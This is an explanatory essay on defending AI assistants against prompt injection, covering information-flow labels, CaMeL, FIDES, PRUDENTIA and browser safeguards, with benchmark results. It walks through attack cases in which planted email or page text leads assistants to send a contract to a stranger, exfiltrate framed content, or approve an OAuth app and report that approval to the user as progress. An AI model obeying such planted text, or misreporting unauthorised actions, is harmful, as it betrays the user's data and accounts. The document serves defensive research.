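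In information-flow control, the application labels each piece of data when the assistant reads it, copies the labels to anything the model makes from that data, and checks them before running a tool. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI assistants in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using a theory of labels that dates from the 1970s. Microsoft, where they work, describes the approach as promising.

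### Two labels and two checks

A secrecy label lists the people who may read a piece of data. An integrity label says whether the data is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have influenced it. When the model makes a new text *z* from *x* and *y*, the new text takes the stricter label of each kind:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

trusted(*z*) = trusted(*x*) and trusted(*y*)

Suppose the user and a supplier are allowed to read an email, and the user and two colleagues are allowed to read a contract. Only the user is then allowed to read a note based on both. If the email is untrusted, so is the note.

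Before the assistant sends anything, the application can make two checks:

Secrecy: recipients ⊆ readers(data sent)

Integrity: trusted(decision) and trusted(recipient)

The secrecy check lets data go only to people who are already allowed to read it. The integrity check prevents untrusted text from determining consequential actions, such as sending mail or making a payment. The model's decision to call a tool takes its label from everything in the model's input at that moment. The body of an email can be untrusted, since otherwise the assistant could never forward a stranger's question to a colleague.

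*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a tool to send data out if either the decision to send it is trusted or every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The user can therefore have a contract sent to a law firm that isn't on the contract's list, because the decision and the address both come from the user. If the decision is untrusted, the assistant can still send the contract, but only to people on the list. A cautious company could require every outgoing email to meet both conditions.

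### Labels in the inbox

Suppose the inbox assistant has a single model, which reads all 40 messages and then, at the stranger's urging, the contract. By default, Costa and colleagues treat a user's request as trusted and public. The main labels would be:

| Value | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The supplier's email, m08 | The user and the supplier | No |
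| The stranger's email, m17 | The user and the stranger | No |
| The stranger's address, taken from m17 | The user and the stranger | No |
| The contract | The user and two colleagues | Yes |
| The model's input after reading all of these | The user | No |

The model now calls "send mail" with the contract attached and the stranger as recipient. The secrecy check fails because the stranger isn't among the contract's readers. The integrity check fails because the model decided to send the email after reading m17, and because the address came from m17. The application therefore refuses to send the email, however persuasive the stranger's message was.

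Unfortunately, the application also blocks the filing of the invoices, because the decision to save them is now untrusted and the colleagues who can open the shared folder aren't permitted readers of the supplier's email. Costa and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. An ordinary assistant completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four groups, and adding labels and checks reduced that to 42%.

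### A planning model and a reading model

One way to let an assistant file messages is to keep their text out of the input of the model that makes the decisions. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposes dividing the work between a planning model, which chooses the tool calls but never receives untrusted text, and a reading model, which processes that text but has no tools. The planning model refers to an email by a name such as `email_1`, so it can forward the email without reading it.

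CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". Going by the accounts of TechSpot and of Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, it works as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
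2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables that the planning model can't see.
3. When the program needs something from a text, the reading model extracts it and returns a value, such as a date or a summary.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from.
5. Before a sensitive call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. It can then run the call, block it or ask the user.

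For the inbox request, the program might look like this:

```
for message in unread_messages():
    summary.add(ask_reader("Summarise this", message))
    if ask_reader("Is an invoice attached?", message):
        save_attachment(message, folder="Invoices")
show(summary)
```

The program contains no call to send mail, and m17 can't add one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that only the planner determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. But the stranger can influence the values that pass through the program, for example by making the reading model answer "yes" so that a fake invoice gets filed.

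The program limits even this influence by asking the reading model about one message at a time. In the previous section, the stranger could get the assistant to file a payslip attached to another message. Here the reading model doesn't see m17 when it decides whether the payslip is an invoice. If the program gave it all 40 messages at once, the stranger could affect every answer.

The planning model also has to write code for data it hasn't seen. An ordinary assistant can look at a search result and work out its format, but CaMeL's planner needs a description of the format beforehand. Most tools in AgentDojo don't have one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of assistants, had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's developers had. It treats this as a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

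### How well CaMeL works

Two papers from 2026 ran CaMeL and Progent, the rule-based system from the previous section, on AgentDojo. The *Kairos* (2026) figures are for two different models:

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026), June | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| | Progent | 24 of 629 (3.8%) | 61% |
| *Kairos*, October | CaMeL | 0.2% and 0.4% | 38% and 40% |
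| | Progent | 11.5% and 5.4% | 78% and 82% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in both tests, but completed about half as many tasks as Progent. Both papers propose their own systems, so there was little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to fit the benchmark. Garby and colleagues found a similar drop on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number it completed. An assistant that fails at more than half of its tasks is hard to recommend for everyday use, though a bank might accept it for a narrow job.

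Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to leak without CaMeL recording them. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is below some threshold. If the balance is above it, CaMeL skips that line and never marks the variable as secret, but the variable's unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. A later line can send an email depending on that value.

The other leak comes from code around the interpreter that retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. The planning model writes its program before any hostile text arrives, so an attacker would have trouble getting it to write code that leaks data this way. These leaks are probably harder to exploit than to demonstrate, but they mean CaMeL's protection isn't absolute.

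The inbox program also contains a branch, since it saves an attachment only if the reading model outputs "yes". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs and concludes that labels that follow data but ignore branches aren't enough for every plan. The interpreter should therefore treat the filing as influenced by the email, and the company has to decide whether to allow a supplier's email that much influence.

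Garby and colleagues built their own assistant, Randori, on a language whose label rules they have proved sound. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the assistant's own program had marked untrusted data as trusted. The language allows such exceptions because real policies need them, so the proof can't rule out a bad exception.

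### FIDES keeps the loop

CaMeL's planner commits itself to a program at the start. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one call, sees the result and then chooses the next. When part of a result is less trusted than the model's current input, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then do one of three things:

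- pass the variable to a tool without opening it
- ask a reading model about it, and get the answer in another variable
- open it, after which the model's input counts as untrusted and the application blocks consequential calls

For the inbox request, the model has to identify which messages have invoices attached. FIDES can restrict the reading model's answer to "yes" or "no" and record that restriction in the label. A stranger can do little with a one-bit answer, so the company might let the model open it and still save files. An answer of any length would be much less safe to open, because it could contain the stranger's instructions. Costa and colleagues designed this exception but didn't test it.

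They published these results for GPT-4o in May 2025. The last column is an average over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks:

| Assistant | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues identified by hand the cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the attack counts leave these out. Hiding text in variables stopped most attacks by itself, but only the checks stopped those in which the model opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. Hiding the text also made it possible to complete some of the tasks that the ordinary assistant could no longer complete once labels and checks were added.

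GPT-4o caused many of the remaining failures by confusing variable names or opening text it didn't need. With the checks on, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks using o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, compared with 41% using GPT-4o. Newer models should handle the variables better still, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES had become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building assistants. According to Microsoft, this version labels data as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or tied to a user's identity. Developers still have to add FIDES to their own assistants and write the policies, so a typical user's assistant may not have these protections.

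### Planning to ask less often

When an application finds a forbidden call, it can ask the user for approval instead of refusing, as assistants without labels already do for most consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests were unfair to label-based systems because the tests compared a label-based assistant that never asks for approval with an ordinary one that, in practice, would need approval all the time. A fairer test would also count how often each assistant needs approval.

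PRUDENTIA adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid calls that would need approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason and list the calls it will make afterwards. The model can also ask the user to endorse a text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

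Kolluri and colleagues tested several models on AgentDojo. These are the averages for GPT-5 over repeated runs of its 97 tasks:

| Assistant | Completed without asking | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed for completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
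| PRUDENTIA | 73% | 80% | 7 |

Cutting approvals from 52 to seven across a benchmark is a large improvement, given how poorly people cope with frequent prompts. But PRUDENTIA needs a capable model. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without asking the user than FIDES did (43% against 50%) and needed three times as many approvals.

PRUDENTIA also costs more to run and takes more turns. Kolluri and colleagues roughly estimate that a banking task on GPT-4o cost 0.4 cents with labels alone, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA. On o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, an office task took 3.6 turns with labels alone, 4.4 with FIDES and 7.3 with PRUDENTIA. Few users would mind paying another three cents, but they might notice the longer wait. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns.

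They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a set of attacks on assistants in simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model and the site, attackers diverted the ordinary assistant from its task in 15% to 61% of cases. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the assistant never had to read anything an outsider had written.

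The claim that no attack succeeds against PRUDENTIA also depends on users, because Kolluri and colleagues assume that users will reject any action caused by a prompt injection. Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers often approved actions they should have refused. People might make fewer of these mistakes with seven prompts than with 52, but the AgentDojo results don't show whether they would.

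### Labels that spread too far, or not far enough

Labels only become stricter as data mixes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. A summary of the 40 messages, for example, is untrusted and readable only by the user. If the assistant saves that summary in memory and loads it the next day, the new task starts with untrusted text in the model's input.

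One response is to keep data apart for as long as possible. For instance, the application could store 40 short summaries with 40 separate labels and combine them only on the user's screen. Costa and colleagues describe an application that works out which messages affected an answer and has the model write it again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each source. These would block less, but the estimates can be wrong, so the company would lose some of the certainty labels are supposed to provide.

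In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that tracking has to cover paraphrases, a text's influence on later decisions, and notes that an assistant keeps between sessions. Their program, NeuroTaint, detected these flows much better than FIDES did in 400 test scenarios. But it works offline, so it can help a company discover that an email has leaked a contract, but it can't stop the email from being sent.

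*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to the same problem. The system records everything the assistant has read and compares outgoing text with all of it, so that rewording a secret doesn't hide its source. This caution makes label explosion worse. The best balance between missed leaks and unnecessary prompts probably depends on the data, since missing a leaked contract harms a law firm far more than an unnecessary prompt does.

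### Who assigns the labels?

The checks depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although someone may since have forwarded it to others. For the integrity labels, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This was reasonable for a first test, but a real company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. If it had trusted calendar event descriptions, the integrity check would have accepted the instructions that Miggo's researchers put in one.

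Users can't be expected to label thousands of files. Michael and Roesner note that in the label-based systems they surveyed, people often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Document stores already record who can open each file, and an application could turn those records into secrecy labels. But the labels would repeat any sharing mistakes, such as the overshared salary spreadsheet.

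Integrity is harder, because a document store doesn't record whom to trust. Treating everything from outside as untrusted is the safest rule, but it blocks the most work. Costa and colleagues mention that an application could mark a document as trusted if it passes a filter for prompt injection. They warn against relying on this too much, since an attack that gets past the filter would also get past the integrity check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests relaxing the labels on digitally signed text, such as documentation from a known developer. A signature proves who wrote the text, which is a better reason to trust it than the absence of suspicious wording.

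Relying on filters and training without labels is risky because attackers can get past them, though it would disrupt far fewer tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attackers defeated a combination of two such defences every time.

### False information in a permitted reply

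Most of these systems check what reaches a tool but not what the assistant shows its user. A stranger's email could make the reading model return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, or one with a false bank account number, and the assistant would be allowed to show it.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to book one hotel, but an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in its reviews. The assistant booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, so the AgentDojo benchmark counted the attack as a success. The paper treats this as a flaw in the benchmark's scoring, because the policy lets public reviews reach the user. That seems fair for a hotel review, but the same policy would also let a false account number reach the user.

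In another AgentDojo task, the user asks for a password-reset link that should be in a recent email. Costa and colleagues' planner failed because it couldn't distinguish trusted from untrusted senders. In a run that Kolluri and colleagues describe, PRUDENTIA found two emails, one from the company's domain and one from an AOL address, and showed the user the link from the company email. Both email bodies were untrusted, and the policy would have let PRUDENTIA show either link.

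The application could help here by using its labels to show the source of each line of a summary. A new account number would then appear next to the address of an unknown sender. Users could check that address before acting, and the sender couldn't change it by writing a more persuasive email, though a careless user could still ignore it.

### Instructions that arrive by mail

Labels limit the assistant most when the user wants it to follow outside text. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the assistant reads. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. In many banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that systems that pass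 only restricted information to the planner often complete fewer tasks or need a separate workflow for each kind of task.

*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the separation by letting the reading model call tools, as long as the labels permit each call. If the user said "do what Anna's email asks", the model could read the email and look up the contract. It couldn't send the contract to the outside law firm without the user's help, because the address comes from untrusted text.

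With PRUDENTIA, the user could endorse Anna's email, and the assistant could then follow all the instructions in it without further prompts. This is convenient if Anna wrote every word. But if an attacker has hidden a line in white text, endorsing the email makes that line trusted too, and the assistant may act on it without asking. The application should therefore show the user the exact text that the model will read, not the email as it appears in the inbox.

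## What should limit an assistant in a signed-in browser?

Scopes, task policies and data labels work best when each tool has a known effect. A "send mail" tool always sends mail, so code can decide when to allow it. In a browser, an assistant mostly uses general tools such as "click" and "type". A click might open a message, send one or delete the whole account. Villa and Tan (2026) point out in *Prismata* that what a click does depends entirely on the website.

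A browser also gives the assistant more access than a connector would. When the user signs in to a website, the site stores a cookie in the browser, which the browser sends with every later request to that site. The assistant's clicks send the same cookie, so the site treats them as the user's own. Nobody requested a scope for this access, and no consent screen described it. It covers every site where the user is signed in, which might include a bank and an employer's payroll system as well as the mailbox in the inbox example.

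### Reading on one site and acting on another

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. This prevents a malicious page in one tab from reading the bank account open in the next. An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as `https`), host name and port number, and two addresses that differ in any of these have different origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `http://www.example.com`, which has a different origin from both `https://www.example.com` and `http://example.com`.

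The policy restricts scripts but leaves people free to copy text from one site to another. An assistant also copies text between sites, but a stranger may have chosen what it copies. Hossen cites a flaw that Brave, a browser company, reported in August 2025 in Comet, Perplexity's competing browser. The user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a public page, and a comment on that page led the assistant to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it back.

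Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser assistants in January and February 2026. In their attack, a malicious page displayed another site in a frame. Text on the page instructed the assistant to include the frame's contents in its summary and enter the summary in a form, which was then automatically submitted to the attacker.

The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for it, so their protection depended on the model resisting the prompt injection. The attack works only on sensitive sites that let other pages embed them in a frame and have fairly loose cookie settings.

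Data can cross between sites by accident too. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the assistant to write a summary of a page into a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the assistant may include the frame's contents. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the assistant reads with its origin and asks the user before writing it to a different origin. It eliminated violations in their tests and added 2% to 6% to running time.

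*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, also recommends extending the same-origin policy to assistants. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this would be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In the inbox example, moving an invoice from the webmail site to the document site crosses origins, so the user would have to approve a step they had already requested. Forwarding a password reset to the stranger happens entirely within the webmail site, so SOPGuard wouldn't require approval.

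When Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The test was severe because they let the attacker control the model's output whenever it had read untrusted text, and because they included attacks within one site, which SOPGuard isn't designed to stop.

### An approval the user never requested

Hossen tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, each controlling a signed-in browser. In one test, the harmful action was approving an outside app on an OAuth-style consent screen. In the other, it was registering a webhook, a web address to which the service would automatically send the account's billing events.

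The consent test had four steps:

1. The user asked the assistant to read a page about a billing export and summarise what to do next.
2. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as a necessary step and linked to it.
3. The assistant followed the link to another origin and pressed "Approve access".
4. It reported the approval to the user as progress.

The note contained no instruction for the model to ignore the user. In the webhook test, the user asked the assistant to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the guide supplied the attacker's address.

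Without a defence, the assistants completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 webhooks). When Hossen replaced the hostile text with harmless text, the assistants didn't attempt the action in any of 92 runs.

Hossen then added an instruction to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt saying that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. Only one of ten succeeded on another version of the pages, which marked the note as untrusted and used terms such as "OAuth consent". Ten runs are too few to give a precise rate, but a developer who tested only the second version would have badly overestimated the instruction's value.

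The other defence was a check by the website, which Hossen calls the authority envelope gate. The envelope is the set of approvals that the user's task authorises. Each entry names the app, the account and the scope, or the webhook's exact address. The website receives the envelope before the assistant opens any page, and completes a request only if

request ∈ envelope

A task that asks only for a summary has an empty envelope, so the website rejects every approval. These are the results across both tests:

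| What the user's task said | Completed without a defence | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this approval or webhook address | 73 of 73 | 0 of 70 |
| Named the approval or webhook address | 19 of 19 | 73 of 73 |
| Named the same app but a different account | Not tested | 0 of 13 |

The gate didn't make the assistants more careful. They sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, and the website rejected all 103 requests. In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five of its runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and sent nothing.

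The gate blocked every attack largely because of its design. The attack tasks had empty envelopes and the website offered no other route to the action, so no request could have succeeded. The more informative results are that the assistants attempted the action in every attack task and that the gate didn't obstruct tasks that named the action.

All of these tests ran on a laboratory website with no login step or further confirmation. The main tests covered two models, with one hostile note per scenario and five to ten runs in each attack condition. The attack was less reliable in other conditions. GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs on the pages with clearer labels, and in none when the note was less direct and in small print.

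Supplying the envelope is the hardest part. Hossen's program recognised two fixed forms of request and gave all others an empty envelope. A real system would have to interpret ordinary requests, as with the task policies described earlier, and could make the same mistakes. The website would also need to detect when an assistant was using the session, and to receive the envelope through a channel that web pages couldn't alter. A company could arrange this for assistants that use its own applications, but for outside webmail it would need the provider's cooperation.

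Some legitimate tasks would also fail. If the user asks for "any pending setup tasks", the gate rejects the webhook even when the address in the guide is genuine. The user then has to repeat the request and include the address.

Even a successful block can leave the user at risk. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the gate stopped, the assistant's final answer listed the approval as a next step. A user who follows that advice will press the button themselves, which a check on the assistant's requests won't prevent. Hossen recommends that the application tell the user directly what the website decided, rather than relying on the assistant's summary.

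### Restricting which sites the assistant can use

A browser can limit an assistant without help from websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design, which keeps two lists for each task:

- **Read-only origins**, whose content the model may receive.
- **Read-writable origins**, where the assistant may also click and type.

In Chrome, a component that receives no untrusted web content lists the sites relevant to the task. Chrome hides the content of all other sites from the assistant, even when it appears in a frame within a permitted page. This should prevent the kind of theft that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated. The assistant can pass data only to sites on a second list. Chrome also limits the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an address can carry private data, as in the ZombieAgent attack.

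A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so untrusted text on the page can't reach it directly.

For the inbox request, Chrome could exclude the bank, the payroll system and the attacker's website. But it would have to put the webmail site on the second list, because the assistant must click on a message to open it, and the assistant could then click "Send" too. A list of sites can't separate reading from sending as Gmail's scopes can, so stopping the email to the stranger would depend on the critic or on a prompt to the user.

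Google published this design in December 2025, but its first version tracked only the read-writable list. Google wanted to learn how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini about two months later and still found the conditions for a cross-origin attack. Google Cloud later described auto browse, Chrome's feature for carrying out tasks, as including both the critic and the restriction to relevant sites.

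### Signing out, or asking first

An assistant can misuse only the accounts it is signed in to. Atlas offered a logged-out mode in which, according to OpenAI, the assistant didn't use existing cookies. That mode suits tasks such as comparing prices, but not summarising an inbox, which requires being signed in. A compromise would be a separate browser profile signed in only to the user's webmail and document sites, so that a hostile message couldn't get the assistant to access the user's bank account.

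Atlas also paused on sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Willison objected that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the assistant carefully at all times. Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands, which suggests that users are unlikely to be that vigilant.

OpenAI shut Atlas down in August 2026, so its safeguards don't necessarily apply to the products that replaced it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that the ChatGPT extension can now act on sites where the user is signed in, if it has the right permissions. In Work mode, which handles longer tasks, it can send messages, fill out forms and, unlike Atlas's assistant, download files. ChatGPT's agent mode, in which Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for the browser, is also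 gone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to Work mode and a cloud browser instead.

Chrome's design requires confirmation in three situations, with different degrees of certainty:

| Before the assistant | How Chrome decides |
|---|---|
| Opens certain banking or medical sites | Code checks a list of sensitive sites |
| Signs in with a saved password | Chrome asks the user, and the model never has direct access to the password |
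| Pays, sends a message or does something similarly consequential | The assistant "will try to pause" for the user |

The third check is the most relevant to the contract but also the least certain, because Chrome must first detect that a click sends a message. In Claude's browser extension, the user's chosen mode determines what happens before a payment, and Skip mode removes the check.

### Limits within a page

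Prismata, by Villa and Tan, restricts individual buttons and pieces of text rather than whole sites. It addresses an attack they call "cross-site prompting", after the older cross-site scripting attack. Despite the name, the attack doesn't require data to move between sites, so a hostile review on an honest shopping site would count.

A web page is a tree of elements, with buttons and text nested inside larger blocks. Prismata uses this structure in three ways:

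1. For each button, link or form field, a model receives the user's task and only the chain of elements that contains it. The model decides whether the task needs that control. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.
2. A model also works down each chain from the top, labelling every element before it receives the next one. If it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it marks everything inside as outsiders' content, and no later label can restore trust.
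3. Code removes outsiders' text that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It rejects any click that the labels don't allow.

In the inbox example, Prismata should disable "Send", because a request to summarise mail and file invoices doesn't need it. Chrome's lists of sites can't distinguish between actions on the same site in this way. Prismata also doesn't require the webmail provider to change anything.

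Villa and Tan tested Prismata with three kinds of hostile pop-up on test sites built from real website software. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 29.9% of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. The loss is small, but the assistant failed most tasks even without Prismata. Model costs for a set of 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62. Total time on model requests rose about two and a half times, although Prismata can run some requests in parallel.

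The method fails when a stranger's text is in the chain above a button and nothing identifies that text beforehand. Villa and Tan examined about 90,000 pieces of strangers' content on 5,664 pages. Only 1.2% of the pieces contained something the assistant could click or fill in, and 0.1% of all pieces contained such a control without a warning sign first.

An inbox could be harder to handle than those pages suggest, because outsiders write most of its text and opening a message often means clicking on the sender's subject line. If Prismata made the message list read-only, the assistant might be unable to open anything. Villa and Tan leave tasks that require full interaction with untrusted content to future work. Prismata also doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task, such as a fake review or, in an inbox, a false bank account number.

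### What a website can declare

Prismata has to infer who wrote each part of a page, but the website's operator usually knows. Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, relies on operators to label elements as trusted or untrusted and to list who may read them. It hides text behind variables, as FIDES does, and prompts the user before an action that would break its rules. On 28 test websites, it blocked every attack and completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

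Those sites had correct labels throughout. If a site is on the user's trusted list, SPIDES treats any unlabeled text there as trusted and public. If a webmail provider forgot to label message bodies, SPIDES would treat the stranger's instructions the same way as the provider's own menus. AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, depends on websites in the same way when the assistant uses a browser.

A permission manifest is a simpler approach. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which a website publishes at a standard address. The idea comes from `robots.txt`, a file that has told search engines' crawlers which pages to avoid since 1994. A webmail site's manifest might include this rule:

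```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#send",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The rule lets an assistant click the element named "send" only with a person's approval. Other rules could forbid clicking a button or limit how often an assistant clicks it. The manifest can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on unsolicited messages. It can also point the assistant to an MCP server that does the same job more reliably than clicking.

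Compliance with the manifest is voluntary. Code in the assistant's browser could check it before each click and block forbidden clicks, but only if the assistant's developer includes that code. Marro and colleagues left enforcement out of the standard because many small sites couldn't afford to run it. They expect the manifest to guide assistants whose developers want to follow the rules, so that websites can concentrate on blocking the others. Experience with `robots.txt` partly supports this, since major search engines generally obey it, but companies that collect as much data as possible often don't.

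Even if every assistant complied, manifests would offer little protection against the stranger's message. The rule above applies equally to an email to the user's law firm and one to a thief, so the user still has to tell them apart. A manifest also reflects the website owner's wishes, which may have more to do with server load than with the user's privacy. A hostile site could put a prompt injection in the manifest's guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted.

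### Who should enforce the limits?

The browser, the website and the assistant's application each have information that the others lack, and different reasons to use it:

| Enforcer | Information it has | Information it lacks | Reason to enforce | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The sites visited and the requests sent | What a click will do on the website's server | Users trust browsers with their accounts | Strict limits make its assistant less capable |
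| Website | The exact action, the account and often who wrote each piece of text | The user's request, and whether a person made the click | It wants to prevent fraud and overload | Checks cost money and can turn away useful traffic |
| Assistant's application | The user's request and everything the model has read | Anything the website doesn't show | Websites may block assistants that break their rules | Users want finished tasks and few prompts |

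Incentives also vary within each row. Marro and colleagues expect online shops to welcome assistants that might recommend their products, but a site funded by advertising loses money when software, rather than people, reads its pages. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing browsers with assistants because they are "under competitive pressure". Firefox AI Mode, the least risky browser in the study, was also the least capable.

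The browser's maker isn't always neutral. Google makes both Chrome and Gemini, so any restriction it puts on Gemini in Chrome makes its own product less capable. Other companies increasingly have to work inside someone else's browser. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that OpenAI found it harder to persuade people to switch browsers than to add features to the one they already used. Parker describes Chrome's site lists as limits on Gemini. Another company's extension works under Chrome's host permissions instead, which were never designed to follow a task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warn about Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it can insert scripts into pages.

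The website is probably the best place for the final check on actions that are hard to undo, because every approval, payment or email has to reach its server, whatever route the assistant took through the pages. The browser could sometimes make the same check. Hossen notes that a webhook request contains the full address, so code in the browser could check it before the request is sent, whereas checking a consent approval requires the website's own record of which app is requesting access.

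In either case, the assistant's application has to supply the user's request. In the inbox example, before the model opened any message, the application would tell the webmail service that the user had authorised no outgoing mail. The service would then reject the email to the stranger. If the user later asked the assistant to send the contract to the law firm, the application would authorise that document and that recipient.

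Technical proposals for carrying such authorisations already exist, but websites have little reason to build the check until assistants send the user's authorisation, and assistant developers have little reason to send it until websites use it.
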